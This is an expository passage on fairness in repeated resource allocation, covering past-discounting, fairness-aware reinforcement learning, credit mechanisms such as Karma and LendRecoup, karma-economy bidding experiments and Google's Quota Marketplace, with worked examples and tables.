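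The guarantee gets much weaker when needs come in runs, as when one busy day at a food bank makes another likely. Suppose an agent is busy on 10 percent of days overall, on 55 percent of the days that follow a busy one and on 5 percent of the days that follow a quiet one. Other agents who see it ask today can compete harder tomorrow, when it is likely to be busy again, and leave it the days it doesn't need. Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos describe this dependence by a number that is 1 for independent days and ½ in this example, because the chance of a busy day after a quiet one is half the overall chance. At ½, an agent with a small share can secure about 17 percent of its ideal utility, and in the worst case no strategy secures more than 33 percent. To secure the 17 percent, the agent should ask less often than its share suggests, which preserves its priority for when it does ask.

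These figures are for the case where everyone else is trying to block the agent. Colleagues who just want to use the microscope will usually do less harm, so actual results should be better. The guarantee is most useful where nobody trusts the other users' reports.

Long jobs require a change to the rule. A gene sequencer may be busy for days with one experiment, and an agent whose turn comes up in the meantime can't interrupt it. Under the modified rule, the allocator refuses further multi-period requests from any agent whose total would exceed half its share of the whole horizon. This restores a guarantee of about half the ideal utility, which is the best possible in this setting. But the allocator must know the length of the horizon and must sometimes refuse a request when no other agent is making one.

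An auction with artificial money gives a similar guarantee for single-period requests. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) credits Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer with first showing that bidders can secure half their ideal utility in such an auction, and calls the dynamic rule much simpler. Under that rule, agents don't choose bids and can't run out of money while the item goes unused. Auctions may still give a better worst-case guarantee. According to *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026), Lin and co-authors later obtained a stronger guarantee by having agents randomize their bids.

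### When someone joins late

All these results assume a fixed set of agents. Kumar and Yeoh describe a problem that arises when the set changes. If Alice is the only participant for ten periods and then Bob joins, a rule that counts all past allocations gives Bob priority until he has caught up, because Alice has received a great deal and he has received nothing.

Suppose one divisible unit is available per period, and Alice and Bob each always want all of it. Alice has already received 10 units when Bob arrives. If priority goes to whoever has received least, Bob gets the whole unit in each of the next ten periods and Alice gets nothing. Alice's earlier use took nothing from Bob, because he wasn't there yet. Kumar and Yeoh suggest that penalizing her for it could be unfair.

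One option is to reset all totals to zero when somebody joins. Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos show that the allocator can do this at any time and that each restart adds only a constant loss to their guarantee, because the guarantee holds up to every period and not just at the end of the horizon. Alice and Bob would then share equally from period 11. In a larger group, however, a restart also cancels imbalances among the existing members. Starting the newcomer at the existing members' average total would avoid both problems in this example.

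Kumar and Yeoh's own answer is past-discounting, which lets old receipts fade. If u(t) is the agent's utility in period t, its discounted total is

Z(t) = γ Z(t−1) + u(t),

where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the rule remembers everything, and at γ = 0 it becomes the static rule. The next table applies max-min fairness to these discounted totals from the moment Bob joins.

| γ | Full periods in which Alice gets nothing | Amount by which Bob stays behind |
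|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

With γ = 0.9, Alice's 10 units count as only 6.5 when Bob arrives, and their value keeps shrinking while Bob receives new units. Their discounted totals become equal during the fifth period. From then on Alice and Bob share equally, and the remaining gap of 5.2 units no longer affects the allocation.

The weight of a past unit falls by half after ln(½)/ln γ periods, which Kumar and Yeoh call the half-life. It is about 7 periods for γ = 0.9 and 69 for γ = 0.99. The weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), so these two values are roughly equivalent to counting the last 10 or 100 periods equally. An administrator can also choose γ to match a desired length of memory. If 95 percent of the weight in a weekly allocation should fall within the past year, γ has to be about 0.944.

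### Fairness in learned policies

Allocators increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and learns a policy for choosing what to do in each situation. Standard methods assume the Markov property, which means that the current situation contains everything relevant to the decision. Fairness over a period of time generally violates this assumption because it depends on past allocations. For example, a server in a doughnut shop who knows only which customers are at the counter can't tell which of them has already had the most doughnuts.

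Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) gave a general account of this problem in *Remembering to Be Fair*. They add a memory, such as each customer's total, to the situation that the program observes. If the reward depends only on this enlarged situation, standard learning methods apply again. They prove that a memory with finitely many possible contents is enough exactly when a machine with finitely many internal states could compute each agent's standing from the history. This condition holds for totals over a limited horizon but not for totals that can grow forever.

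A program with a larger memory has more situations to learn about. Alamdari and co-authors reduce this burden by having the program reuse its experience. After it gives a customer a doughnut, it can calculate what the totals and reward would have been if the customers had started with different totals, and learn from those imagined cases too. This works because the totals affect fairness but not who comes to the counter.

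They tested the method, called FairQCM, in a simulated shop with five customers and 100 doughnuts, baked one at a time. A doughnut given to an absent customer was wasted. FairQCM achieved higher Nash welfare than programs that stored the same totals but didn't use the imagined cases. It also did better than a neural network that had to learn what to remember, though that network quickly learned to avoid waste. The ranking was similar in a simulation of bank lending to two groups, where the aim was to give both groups the same number of loans while earning a profit of at least 10 percent.

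Alamdari and co-authors expected that programs would often not run long enough for growing totals to cause trouble. Kumar and Yeoh argue that the trouble starts fairly early. If utility per period is at most u_max, an undiscounted total can reach T × u_max after T periods. A discounted total can't exceed

u_max × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = u_max / (1 − γ),

however long the horizon. With γ = 0.9 and a maximum of 1 per period, the limit is 10. Suppose a program rounds the totals of ten agents to whole units. It then has to distinguish about 10¹⁰ combinations with discounting, but about 10⁴⁰ without it over 10,000 periods. A neural network doesn't store a separate answer for each combination, but it still has to act sensibly on totals unlike those it has usually met in training.

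Averaging the totals over time keeps the numbers small but doesn't fully solve the problem. The effect of a new unit on an average depends on how many periods have passed, so the program has to track that number too. The latest allocation also counts for only 1/t of the average in period t, so it hardly matters after a long history. Kumar and Yeoh's earlier paper *DECAF* (2025) reports the same difficulty with measures of relative inequality, which early actions change a lot and later ones barely affect.

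Their experiment had ten agents and two indivisible units per period. Most agents' need for a unit varied between 0 and 1, but two agents always had needs between 0.8 and 1, so a program that maximized immediate benefit would keep favoring them. The reward was weighted 90 percent toward improvements in fairness and 10 percent toward total utility. Kumar and Yeoh trained programs with different values of γ on horizons of 100 to 10,000 periods and repeated every test ten times.

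Programs with undiscounted totals did well on horizons of up to 500 periods, but at 10,000 periods they were no fairer than programs with no memory. Discounting kept inequality low even on the longest horizon. The best γ depended on the objective. A value of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, which rewards help to any agent, but max-min fairness needed 0.99. It rewards only help to the worst-off agent, so the program receives useful feedback less often.

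These results show a difficulty for one common learning method, but part of it may come from limited training. Each program trained for a million periods, which is 10,000 complete runs when the horizon is 100 and only 100 when it is 10,000. On the longest horizon, a program with undiscounted totals passed through each range of totals only about 100 times, so it had little data to learn from in any one range.

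There are other ways to keep the numbers small. Alamdari and co-authors tested a memory that stores only how far each agent is above the lowest total, and another that resets to zero whenever all totals are equal. For max-min fairness, subtracting the lowest total loses no information needed for the choice, which depends only on the differences between totals. These differences stay small if the policy is reasonably fair and every agent keeps asking. Kumar and Yeoh didn't test such memories, so their experiment doesn't establish that learned policies have to forget the past.

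The dynamic max-min rule doesn't need this kind of help, because it follows a formula and a computer can compare totals in the millions as easily as totals below 10. Where a simple rule is good enough, discounting can be justified only by fairness.

### What discounting forgives

Kumar and Yeoh base that case on psychology. People tend to give less weight to distant events and to forgive old wrongs more readily than recent ones. This may help explain why participants would accept a rule that gives older allocations less weight, but it doesn't show that the rule is right. Someone who went without may have good reason to object when others are ready to move on. Kumar and Yeoh also say that full memory is especially relevant in long-term healthcare and education funding, where past disparities matter.

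Suppose instead that Bob is there from the start and wants the unit in every period, but an administrator gives it to Alice ten times in a row. The totals are again 10 and 0. With γ = 0.9, Bob gets priority for the same four periods and part of a fifth, and then stays 5.2 units behind. Here Bob lost units that he could have used, whereas in the original story Alice did nothing to deprive him. The rule can't treat the two cases differently because their discounted totals are identical.

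Discounting does respond to a continuing disadvantage. If the administrator keeps passing Bob over, his recent total stays low and his claim to the next unit stays strong. Once the mistreatment stops, his past losses begin to count for less. Delaying the correction of an imbalance also reduces how much the allocator has to make up.

Agents who rarely need the resource also lose out, even if nobody has mistreated them. If the third agent in the earlier pool of 3 units wants nothing for 100 periods while the others use 1.5 units each per period, the others' discounted totals level off at about 15 with γ = 0.9. When the third agent then needs the pool, it has first claim on all of it for three periods and on most of it for a fourth. Its claim would be almost the same after 50 periods of absence, or after 300. Full memory would give it the whole pool for 50 periods, which seems excessive if the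 others also have urgent work, but the discounted rule gives almost no weight to most of its absence.

How quickly past allocations should be discounted depends partly on how long a shortage does harm. A few lost hours of processor time may stop mattering once a project is finished, so a half-life of some weeks could be reasonable. A school that went without funding for years may have pupils who are still behind, and a short half-life would remove its claim to priority while the harm continues. Whatever the value of γ, the allocator can't tell whether Bob arrived late or was passed over by the administrator without a record of who was present and what they wanted at the time, as well as what each person received.

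## Credits for giving up resources earlier

A running total records how much an agent has received, but not whether the agent gave anything up. Suppose agents A and B own 1 unit of capacity each. For ten periods, A wants 1 unit and B wants nothing, so B's unit goes unused. In period 11, each wants 2 units. A has received 10 units and B none, so the dynamic max-min rule gives both units to B. But B never lent anything, because A never needed more than its own unit. A rule that counted lending would give them 1 unit each.

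If the agents use the whole pool every period, an agent's running total and its lending balance contain the same information. After t periods, an agent with endowment e has a lending balance of te minus its running total. The balance is easier to interpret because zero means that the agent has lent as much as it has borrowed. In an earlier example from Freeman and colleagues, agents A, B and C own 3 units each and use 1, 2 and 6 units in each of nine periods. Their running totals are 9, 18 and 54, and their lending balances are 18, 9 and −27. Both measures rank A first, but only the balances show directly that B is also a lender and that C owes all the units lent. In period 10 the dynamic rule still gave the whole pool to A, which left B worse off than it would have been without sharing.

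Credit rules keep this kind of balance and let agents use it to claim resources later.

### How Karma works

Karma is a credit rule that Vuppalapati and colleagues designed for shared computing resources. The administrator first chooses a number g between 0 and 1, the fraction of its endowment that an agent is sure to get whenever it asks. Each period then has four steps:

1. Every agent with endowment e gets what it wants, up to ge units.
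2. The other (1 − g)e units of its endowment go into a common pool, and the agent receives one credit for each of them.
3. An agent that wants less than ge units donates the difference to the pool. It earns a credit for a donated unit only if somebody borrows it.
4. Agents that want more than ge units borrow from the pool and pay one credit per unit. If the pool is too small, each unit goes to whichever borrower has the most credits at that moment.

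Donated units go out first, starting with those of the donor that has the fewest credits. This keeps balances close together.

In an earlier example, three users shared 6 units in each of five periods, and each wanted 10 units in total. The static max-min rule gave one user all 10 and another only 5. The next table shows what happens under Karma if g is ½ and everyone starts with 6 credits.

| Period | Credits of A, B and C at the start | Units received |
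|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7 | 3, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 4, 8, 9 | 0, 3, 0 |
| 4 | 6, 7, 11 | 1, 1, 4 |
| 5 | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 |
| End | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 in total |

User C wants very little at first and has 11 credits by period 4. All three users then want more than their guaranteed 1 unit, and C gets all 3 units in the pool.

An agent without credits can't borrow, even if units are idle. To prevent this waste, Karma gives everyone a very large starting balance, since only the differences between balances affect priority. A newcomer starts with the average balance of the existing members.

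The choice of g matters a great deal. In the three-agent example where the static rule gives 4, 4 and 1, Karma gives totals of

3 + g, 3 + g and 3 − 2g.

With g = 0, each agent gets 3 units in total. With g = 1, the totals are again 4, 4 and 1. The third agent has earned 2 credits by the last period, but it can't spend them because the other two agents are using their own guaranteed units, which leaves the pool empty.

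### Karma's tests and its proofs

Vuppalapati and colleagues tested Karma with g = ½ on the 15-minute Snowflake record described earlier, in which 100 users share memory. Data that don't fit in a user's memory have to come from storage that is 50 to 100 times slower, so a user's speed depends closely on how much memory it gets.

| | Fixed equal shares | Static max-min rule | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|
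| Fastest user's throughput relative to the slowest's | 7.8 | 4.3 | 1.8 |

Under Karma, the best-off user received 1.5 times as much memory relative to demand as the worst-off, compared with 4 times under the static rule. Both rules used about 95 percent of the memory and had about the same total throughput. Karma also cut the disparity in average response times by a factor of 2.4, but cut the disparity for the slowest one in a thousand requests by a factor of only 1.2.

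In another test, some users always asked for at least their full endowment, even when they needed less. These users donated nothing, so they earned fewer credits. When they switched to honest requests, the fraction of their demand that Karma met rose by a factor of 1.17 to 1.6, with the largest gains when few other users were sharing. This is good evidence that exaggerating demand doesn't benefit users, but the test didn't cover users who ask for too little.

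The paper proves that the same limits on gains from false reports apply to Karma as to the dynamic rule. Exaggerating demand never helps a user, and understating it raises the user's total by at most half. A user that understates its demand and wrongly guesses others' later demands can have its total divided by (n + 2)/2, where n is the number of users, or by 3 when there are four users. The paper also proves that Karma makes the lowest running total as high as possible at the end of each period, given what has already happened.

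However, all these proofs assume g = 0. Zahedi and Freeman point out that Karma is then the dynamic max-min rule, which is not strategyproof and does not satisfy sharing incentives. The measurements used positive g, so the theorems don't apply to them. For positive g, the limits on misreporting remain unproved, and the three-agent example shows that the fairness theorem is false. With g = ½, the third agent finishes with 2 units, although the last period's pool could have raised it to 3.

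Guaranteeing half the endowment doesn't always satisfy sharing incentives either. In the ten-period example, B would have had 21 units alone, but Karma with g = ½ gives it 19.5. Setting g = 1 does satisfy sharing incentives, but it leaves lenders with credits they can't spend when the pool is crowded.

### Five conditions for credit fairness

Zahedi and Freeman define *credit fairness* to describe what a lender should be able to expect. A rule is credit fair if it is possible to keep a balance of credits for every agent, starting at zero, that always meets five conditions:

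1. An agent that uses less than its endowment loses no credits and gains at most one for each unit it leaves. An agent that uses more gains none and loses at most one for each extra unit.
2. If the other agents together use more than they own, the remaining agent earns at least one credit for each unit of the excess.
3. The total number of credits never grows.
4. An agent that is not in debt can always have its endowment if it wants it. An agent in debt can have its endowment minus the debt.
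5. No agent gets more than its endowment plus its credits while another agent that wants more gets less than *its* endowment plus credits.

This mechanism differs most from Karma in its fourth condition, which guarantees lenders their whole endowment and lets borrowers' guarantees shrink as their debts grow. Karma guarantees everyone the same fraction.

A rule that is both credit fair and efficient also satisfies sharing incentives. This follows from how credits change when agents want at least as much as the pool holds. In such a period, an efficient rule uses every unit. If one agent uses x units less than it owns, the others together use x more than they own, so the second condition gives the lender at least x credits and the first allows no more. Because the total can't grow, borrowers must lose a full credit for every unit they borrow. Each agent's credits therefore change by its endowment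 minus its allocation.

In such a period, an agent's use plus its change in credits equals its endowment, which is at least as much as it could have used alone. When there is enough for everyone, the agent gets all it wants and pays at most one credit for each unit above its endowment, so the sum is again at least what it would have used alone. Adding up the periods gives

total use + credit balance ≥ total use outside the pool.

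An agent could therefore be worse off than outside the pool only while its balance was positive. In the first period in which its total fell behind, it would have to receive less than it would have used alone, which the fourth condition permits only if the agent is in debt. The shortfall can repay the debt but can't make the balance positive, so by the inequality the agent's total can't have fallen behind.

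### When a false report pays

Zahedi and Freeman prove that no credit-fair and efficient rule can also be strategyproof (agents never gain by lying) if it is anonymous (it treats agents the same way whatever their names). It is an open question whether a rule that is not anonymous can be credit-fair, efficient and strategyproof.

Their proof uses agents A, B and C, who own 1 unit each and have these demands:

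| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wants | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B wants | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C wants | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The conditions determine every allocation. The next table shows the allocations when A is honest and when A claims to want nothing in period 1.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
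| A, honest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| A, lying | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5.5 |

If A is honest, it uses its own unit in period 1 and earns no credit, while C lends a unit to B. In period 2 both A and C want 2 units, and C's credit entitles it to the extra one. By period 5 B no longer owes anything and can insist on its endowment, so A gets only 2 of the 3 units.

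A becomes a lender too by asking for nothing in period 1. A and C then have equal credits and split period 2's pool evenly. B borrows 2 units instead of 1 and still owes 1 when period 5 begins. B therefore has no claim on its own endowment, and A gets everything. A gives up 1 unit at the start and recovers 1.5 later, at C's expense.

To plan this, A had to know what everyone would want four periods later, which few users of a real system could predict. Still, the example shows that honesty isn't always best. A rule can be strategyproof if it gives up either credit fairness or efficiency. The static max-min rule is efficient and strategyproof but not credit fair. A rule that gives each agent only its own endowment is strategyproof and credit fair but wastes whatever the owner doesn't need.

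### LendRecoup

Zahedi and Freeman also give a rule, LendRecoup, that is both efficient and credit fair. If the pool can meet every demand, it does so. If it can't, each agent has a claim equal to its endowment plus its credits, or its demand if that is smaller. An agent whose debt exceeds its endowment has no claim. LendRecoup then does one of two things:

- If the claims add up to more than the pool, it divides the pool by water-filling and gives nobody more than its claim.
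- Otherwise, it meets every claim and uses the rest to raise the lowest running totals, as the dynamic rule would.

An agent earns a credit for each unit it lends and spends one for each unit it borrows. It earns nothing for capacity that nobody borrows. In the opening example, B would therefore have no credits after ten idle periods, and A and B would split the pool evenly.

Here is how LendRecoup handles the three-agent example with static totals of 4, 4 and 1:

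| Period | Credits at the start | Claims | Units received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |
| 3 | −1, −1, 2 | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 3 |

Everyone finishes with 3 units and no credits. The entire gain from pooling now goes to the agent that lent 2 units, instead of to the two borrowers.

LendRecoup also fixes the problem in the ten-period example. When period 10 begins, A, B and C have credits of 18, 9 and −27. A and B each have a claim of 9 units, which is as much as each wants, and C has no claim. A and B get 4.5 units each, so B ends with 22.5 units instead of the 18 it received under the dynamic rule.

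Under the dynamic rule, credits still can't help an agent whose need comes first, because it hasn't lent anything yet. Credits also don't fade over time, so an agent that returns after a long absence can claim the whole pool for many periods.

The impossibility result implies that LendRecoup isn't strategyproof. Zahedi and Freeman prove a weaker property, that no false report can increase what an agent gets in the current period. But they give no limit, like the one for the dynamic rule, on how much an agent could gain over the whole horizon.

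### Four rules on the same records

The Google cluster simulation described earlier compared LendRecoup with the static rule, the dynamic rule and Karma with g = ½. Zahedi and Freeman ran it 50 times. These are the averages:

| | LendRecoup | Dynamic | Static | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents worse off than alone | 0% | 35.8% | 0% | 36.5% |
| Lowest total relative to what the agent would get alone | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
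| Totals per unit of endowment: worst relative to best | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Totals per unit of endowment: worst relative to median | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Totals relative to being alone: worst relative to best | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Totals relative to being alone: worst relative to median | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Nash welfare relative to no sharing | 1.018 | 1.019 | 1.017 | 1.019 |

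Karma leaves about as many agents worse off as the dynamic rule does, but even the agent that does worst keeps 96 percent of what it would have had alone. Losses this small may be tolerable within one company, where teams can't easily leave, but may be harder to justify to a partner that paid for its own machines.

The two rows on totals per unit of endowment give higher scores when agents get equal results for equal contributions. They don't account for when an agent needs the resource or how much it could have used without the pool. The dynamic rule directly targets this kind of equality, so it scores highest, closely followed by Karma. LendRecoup scores only about 60 percent as high as the dynamic rule because it does not push an agent below its standalone total to help one that is further behind.

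The measures in the next two rows are higher when agents gain more equally from joining. An agent with short bursts of demand gets little use from a fixed endowment, so even a modest amount from the pool can multiply its total many times. One such agent is enough to bring the ratio of the smallest gain to the largest close to zero. Comparing the worst-off agent with the median is more informative. LendRecoup scores highest on that measure, but its lead of 0.02 to 0.04 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.1 between runs.

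The four rules score almost the same on Nash welfare. All are efficient and produce the same total utility, and the measure uses logarithms weighted by endowment, which compress the remaining differences. The choice between LendRecoup and the dynamic rule therefore depends mainly on whether agents have a right to what they own. If they do, LendRecoup protects that right and still improves greatly on the static rule.

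### Bidding with credits

Agents in Karma and LendRecoup report how much they want but not how badly they want it. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) instead let agents decide how many credits each occasion is worth. They study a large population in which two randomly chosen agents at a time compete for something only one can have, such as a ride at rush hour or the right to cross an intersection first. Their credits are also called karma, but the rule differs from that of the Karma mechanism above.

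Each agent secretly bids up to the number of credits it holds. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid, either directly to the loser or into a fund that the system redistributes to everyone. If two drivers at an intersection have 9 credits each and bid 6 and 2, the first crosses and has 3 credits left. The second waits and, under direct payment, has 15 credits for the next time. The total never changes, so the scheme can run forever without a central authority issuing more.

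An agent's bid depends on its urgency, how many credits it has left, and how soon it will need them. Elokda and co-authors prove that there is always a stationary equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing how it bids and the distribution of credit balances stays the same over time. The proof does not show that the equilibrium is unique or that people would learn to reach it. Agents need not bid their true urgency, as long as the more urgent one usually wins. In the paper's numerical analysis, the more urgent agent nearly always won when agents cared enough about the future.

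A smaller example makes the incentive clear. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, imagine a fast lane with room for half of all drivers on each of two days. Every driver has one token, good for one trip. On either day a trip in the fast lane is equally likely to be worth a low amount, l, or a high amount, h. Should a driver with a low value on the first day use the token? The case most favorable to using it is when nobody else bids that day and everybody bids on the next. The driver then gets l for certain by bidding now. Waiting gives a one-half chance of a trip worth (l + h)/2 on average. Waiting is better if

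(l + h)/4 > l, or h > 3l.

Above that threshold, drivers do best to save the token for an urgent trip whatever the others do.

Bids of this kind compare a person's need today only with that person's other needs. A driver who describes every trip as ten times more urgent still has the same credits to spread across the same trips. The 2025 paper therefore recommends Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, as the measure of success. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten doesn't change which allocation maximizes that product. The paper also shows that, under certain conditions, the equilibrium of a karma economy maximizes Nash welfare over the long run.

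American food banks already use a similar system. They bid "shares" for donated food, and at the end of each day the system redistributes the shares from winning bids.

### An experiment with people

In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people without training can use such a scheme. They recruited 400 participants online and divided them into 20 groups of 20. Everyone began with 9 credits and played 50 rounds. In each round, a program paired the participants at random and privately showed them how many points a win would be worth. The higher bidder won the points and gave up the credits they had bid, which the program divided equally among the group. Participants with more points earned more money.

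The experiment used two distributions of urgency, both with an average of 3 points. In half the groups, a win was worth 1 or 5 points with equal probability. In the others, it was worth 9 points a quarter of the time and 1 point otherwise. Under each distribution, half the groups could bid any whole number of credits they held, and the rest could bid only zero or half their balance.

Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than the benchmark of random allocation, which ignores urgency. The average gain over this benchmark was 5.2 percent when urgency was frequent and moderate and 9.5 percent when it was rare and high. Always choosing the more urgent participant in each pair would have raised scores by 33 and 50 percent respectively, so the groups achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain. Restricting the choice of bids made no significant difference overall.

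Much of the loss came from participants who bid too much when little was at stake. Participants whose bids were on average within about one credit of the equilibrium strategy did almost as well as the theory predicts, and those who were off by two or three credits generally still gained. The participants with the lowest scores bid about the same whether a round was urgent or not.

Elokda and co-authors report that 90 percent of participants did better than under random allocation. They ranked participants by their gains and compared each tenth with the same tenth in simulated random allocations. This is a fair way to compare two distributions, but it doesn't show that 90 percent of participants beat their own expected score. In the third-lowest tenth, for example, the median participant scored 2.2 percent less than the average under random allocation, compared with 13.1 percent less for the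 same tenth in the simulations. Most of the lowest tenth's disadvantage came from the 23 people who dropped out, for whom the program bid zero.

The scheme therefore worked for inexperienced players, though far less well than in theory. They played for only a few dollars and had little time to learn in fifty quick rounds. Food banks that bid every day have more practice and more at stake.

### When some units are worth more than others

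Rules that only count units treat a low-priority experiment the same as an urgent product launch. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Karma and to every other rule in which a unit always costs the same number of credits. In its example, 2 units are available in each of two periods, and agents A and B each want both units every time. A values each unit at 1 in the first period and at almost nothing in the second, while B's values are the reverse. Their requests look identical, so a rule that counts units splits both periods evenly, and each agent gets a total value of about 1. Each would have gotten a value of 2 by taking both units in the period when it valued them most.

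Strategic requests don't solve the problem. Suppose B wants nothing in the first period, A values units then at 0.4, and both value units in the second period at 1. Under the dynamic rule, A gets 0.8 if it takes both early units, because B then has priority for both later ones. If A asks for nothing, the two agents split the second period and A gets 1. So A lets both early units go to waste. LendRecoup halves this waste. A can use its own unit in the first period without going into debt, because it borrowed nothing, and still receive 1 unit in the second, but B's first-period unit stays idle.

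The solution in *Quota Marketplace* is to let prices change. Google uses this system to allocate several hundred thousand chips for training machine-learning models. Managers give each team an income of credits, which the team can save. About once a minute, the system sets a price p for each type of chip so that demand matches supply. A team that wants d chips and bids b credits receives

min( d, b/p ).

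Prices rise when many teams want the same chips, so teams have a reason to postpone less valuable work. Software places the bids, and users can set a maximum price for a job.

Prices can also help an agent whose need comes early, which neither the dynamic rule nor LendRecoup can do. In a variant of the three-agent example, the third agent wants its 6 units in period 1 and nothing afterwards, and each agent has 3 credits for the three periods. If the others know that prices will be lower later, they wait. The third agent then spends all its credits in period 1 and gets the whole pool, and everyone finishes with 3 units. If the others don't foresee the lower prices and spend 1 credit per period, the price in period 1 rises to 5/3 credits per unit. The third agent then gets 1.8 units, still more than the 1 unit it would get under either of the other rules.

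Sivan and co-authors prove that the market's allocation is efficient even when values differ. An allocation that made somebody better off and nobody worse off would cost more credits in total at the going prices. But both allocations contain the same units, so they must cost the same. They also prove that an agent that pays on average at most f times the overall average price receives at least 1/f of its fair share of units. An agent that can work only at the busiest times may have a high f and so a weak guarantee.

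Both results rely on the strong assumptions that agents know their later demands and the later prices, spend their credits optimally, and are too small to affect prices. These assumptions are more plausible for a company with thousands of users than for three laboratories that share a microscope.

At Google, the marketplace kept 93 percent of one popular type of chip busy, compared with 75 percent in a traditional pool of similar size with fixed allocations. Leftover work with no assigned priority took up about 6 percent of capacity in the marketplace and 34 percent in the traditional pool. This is a large improvement, but because the comparison is only with fixed allocations, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing prices or how much a simpler credit rule could have achieved.

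Credits that come from managers also change what fairness means. An agent in a pool of owned machines earns priority by lending, whereas a team's claim in the marketplace depends on how important the company considers its work. A team that waits can still save its income for later. The marketplace also allows new kinds of manipulation. For example, because teams pay only for jobs that run, a team could raise everyone else's prices for free by submitting a huge job that is almost impossible to schedule. Charging for allocated chips would discourage this, but teams would sometimes pay for chips they couldn't use because of scheduling failures.

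## Updating fairness weights when demand cannot be forecast

In a credit market, agents decide for themselves how much each period matters to them. An allocator can instead give each agent a weight, choose the allocation with the highest weighted utility in each period, and raise the weight of any agent who falls behind. Unlike the reserves on the food truck, this method needs no forecast of demand, and it can work even when the allocator learns how useful an allocation was only after making it.

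### Where the weights come from

The fairness measure determines the weights. Under α-fairness, an agent with average utility u has weight u^(−α), because a small gain for that agent raises the score by that much per unit. Suppose two agents have average utilities of 4 and 1. At α = 0, both weights are 1. Under Nash welfare (α = 1), the weights are 1/4 and 1, and at α = 2 they are 1/16 and 1.

As α grows, the better-off agent's relative weight shrinks toward zero, and the allocator gives priority to whoever has received least, as the dynamic max-min rule does. For smaller α, the allocator also considers how much each agent would benefit from the next unit. With weights of ¼ and 1, the better-off agent still gets that unit if it would benefit more than four times as much as the other.

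### Fairness regret

Si Salem and colleagues study an allocator that has to choose an allocation x_t before it learns the period's utilities. For example, the operator of a network has to decide which files to store close to users before they request them. A policy's fairness regret is

max over x of F( (1/T) Σₜ u_t(x) ) − F( (1/T) Σₜ u_t(x_t) ),

where u_t(x) lists the agents' utilities from allocation x in period t. The first term is the score of the best single allocation, chosen in hindsight and repeated in every period. The second is the score of what the policy did. A guarantee has to cover every permitted sequence of demands, and the aim is for regret to approach zero as the horizon grows.

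At α = 0, this is the ordinary regret of online learning, the study of repeated decisions without a forecast. Standard online learning methods rely on adding up a separate score for each period. Horizon fairness has no such score because F applies only to the averages at the end.

Weights get around this problem. For Nash welfare, they rest on the identity

log u = min over w > 0 of ( wu − log w − 1 ).

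The minimum is at w = 1/u. If u is ½, then w is 2 and the expression equals 1 − log 2 − 1, or log ½. For any fixed w, the expression in brackets is linear in u, so its value at the average utility is the average of its values in the separate periods. With the right weights, an allocator could therefore handle each period separately. It doesn't know them, so it has to learn the weights and the allocation together.

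### The online horizon-fair policy

The policy of Si Salem and colleagues starts with any allocation and any weights in a permitted range. The range reflects how high or low an agent's average utility might plausibly be under the best fixed allocation. For Nash welfare, each period then has four steps:

1. The allocator carries out the current allocation.
2. It observes each agent's utility u and how that utility would have changed with a slightly different allocation.
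3. It changes each weight from w to w + s(1/w − u), where s is a step size, and keeps the result within the permitted range.
4. It moves the allocation in the direction that would have increased weighted utility in the period just ended, using the weights from before step 3. If the result isn't possible, it takes the nearest allocation that is.

In step 3, 1/w is the average utility that matches the current weight. An agent's weight rises if it gets less than this and falls if it gets more. For other values of α, w^(−1/α) replaces 1/w. The step size shrinks over time, so individual periods matter less. The allocator doesn't need to know the horizon's length.

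Suppose two agents share one unit per period, and each agent's utility equals its share, except that in period 1 agent 2 turns out to have no use for the resource. Both weights start at 2, which matches an average utility of ½. For simple arithmetic, the step size is fixed at 1 for the weights and 0.1 for agent 1's share.

| Period | Agent 1's share | Weights at the start | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
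| 1 | 50% | 2.00 and 2.00 | 0.50 and 0 |
| 2 | 70% | 2.00 and 2.50 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| 3 | 65% | 1.80 and 2.60 | 0.65 and 0.35 |
| 4 | 57% | 1.71 and 2.63 | 0.57 and 0.43 |
| 5 | 48% | 1.72 and 2.58 | 0.48 and 0.52 |

After period 1, one update raises agent 2's weight because it got nothing, while the other moves the allocation toward agent 1 because only agent 1 could use its share. Once agent 2 can use the resource again, its higher weight moves the allocation back toward it. By period 5 agent 2 gets more than half, and in period 6 its share would be 61 percent.

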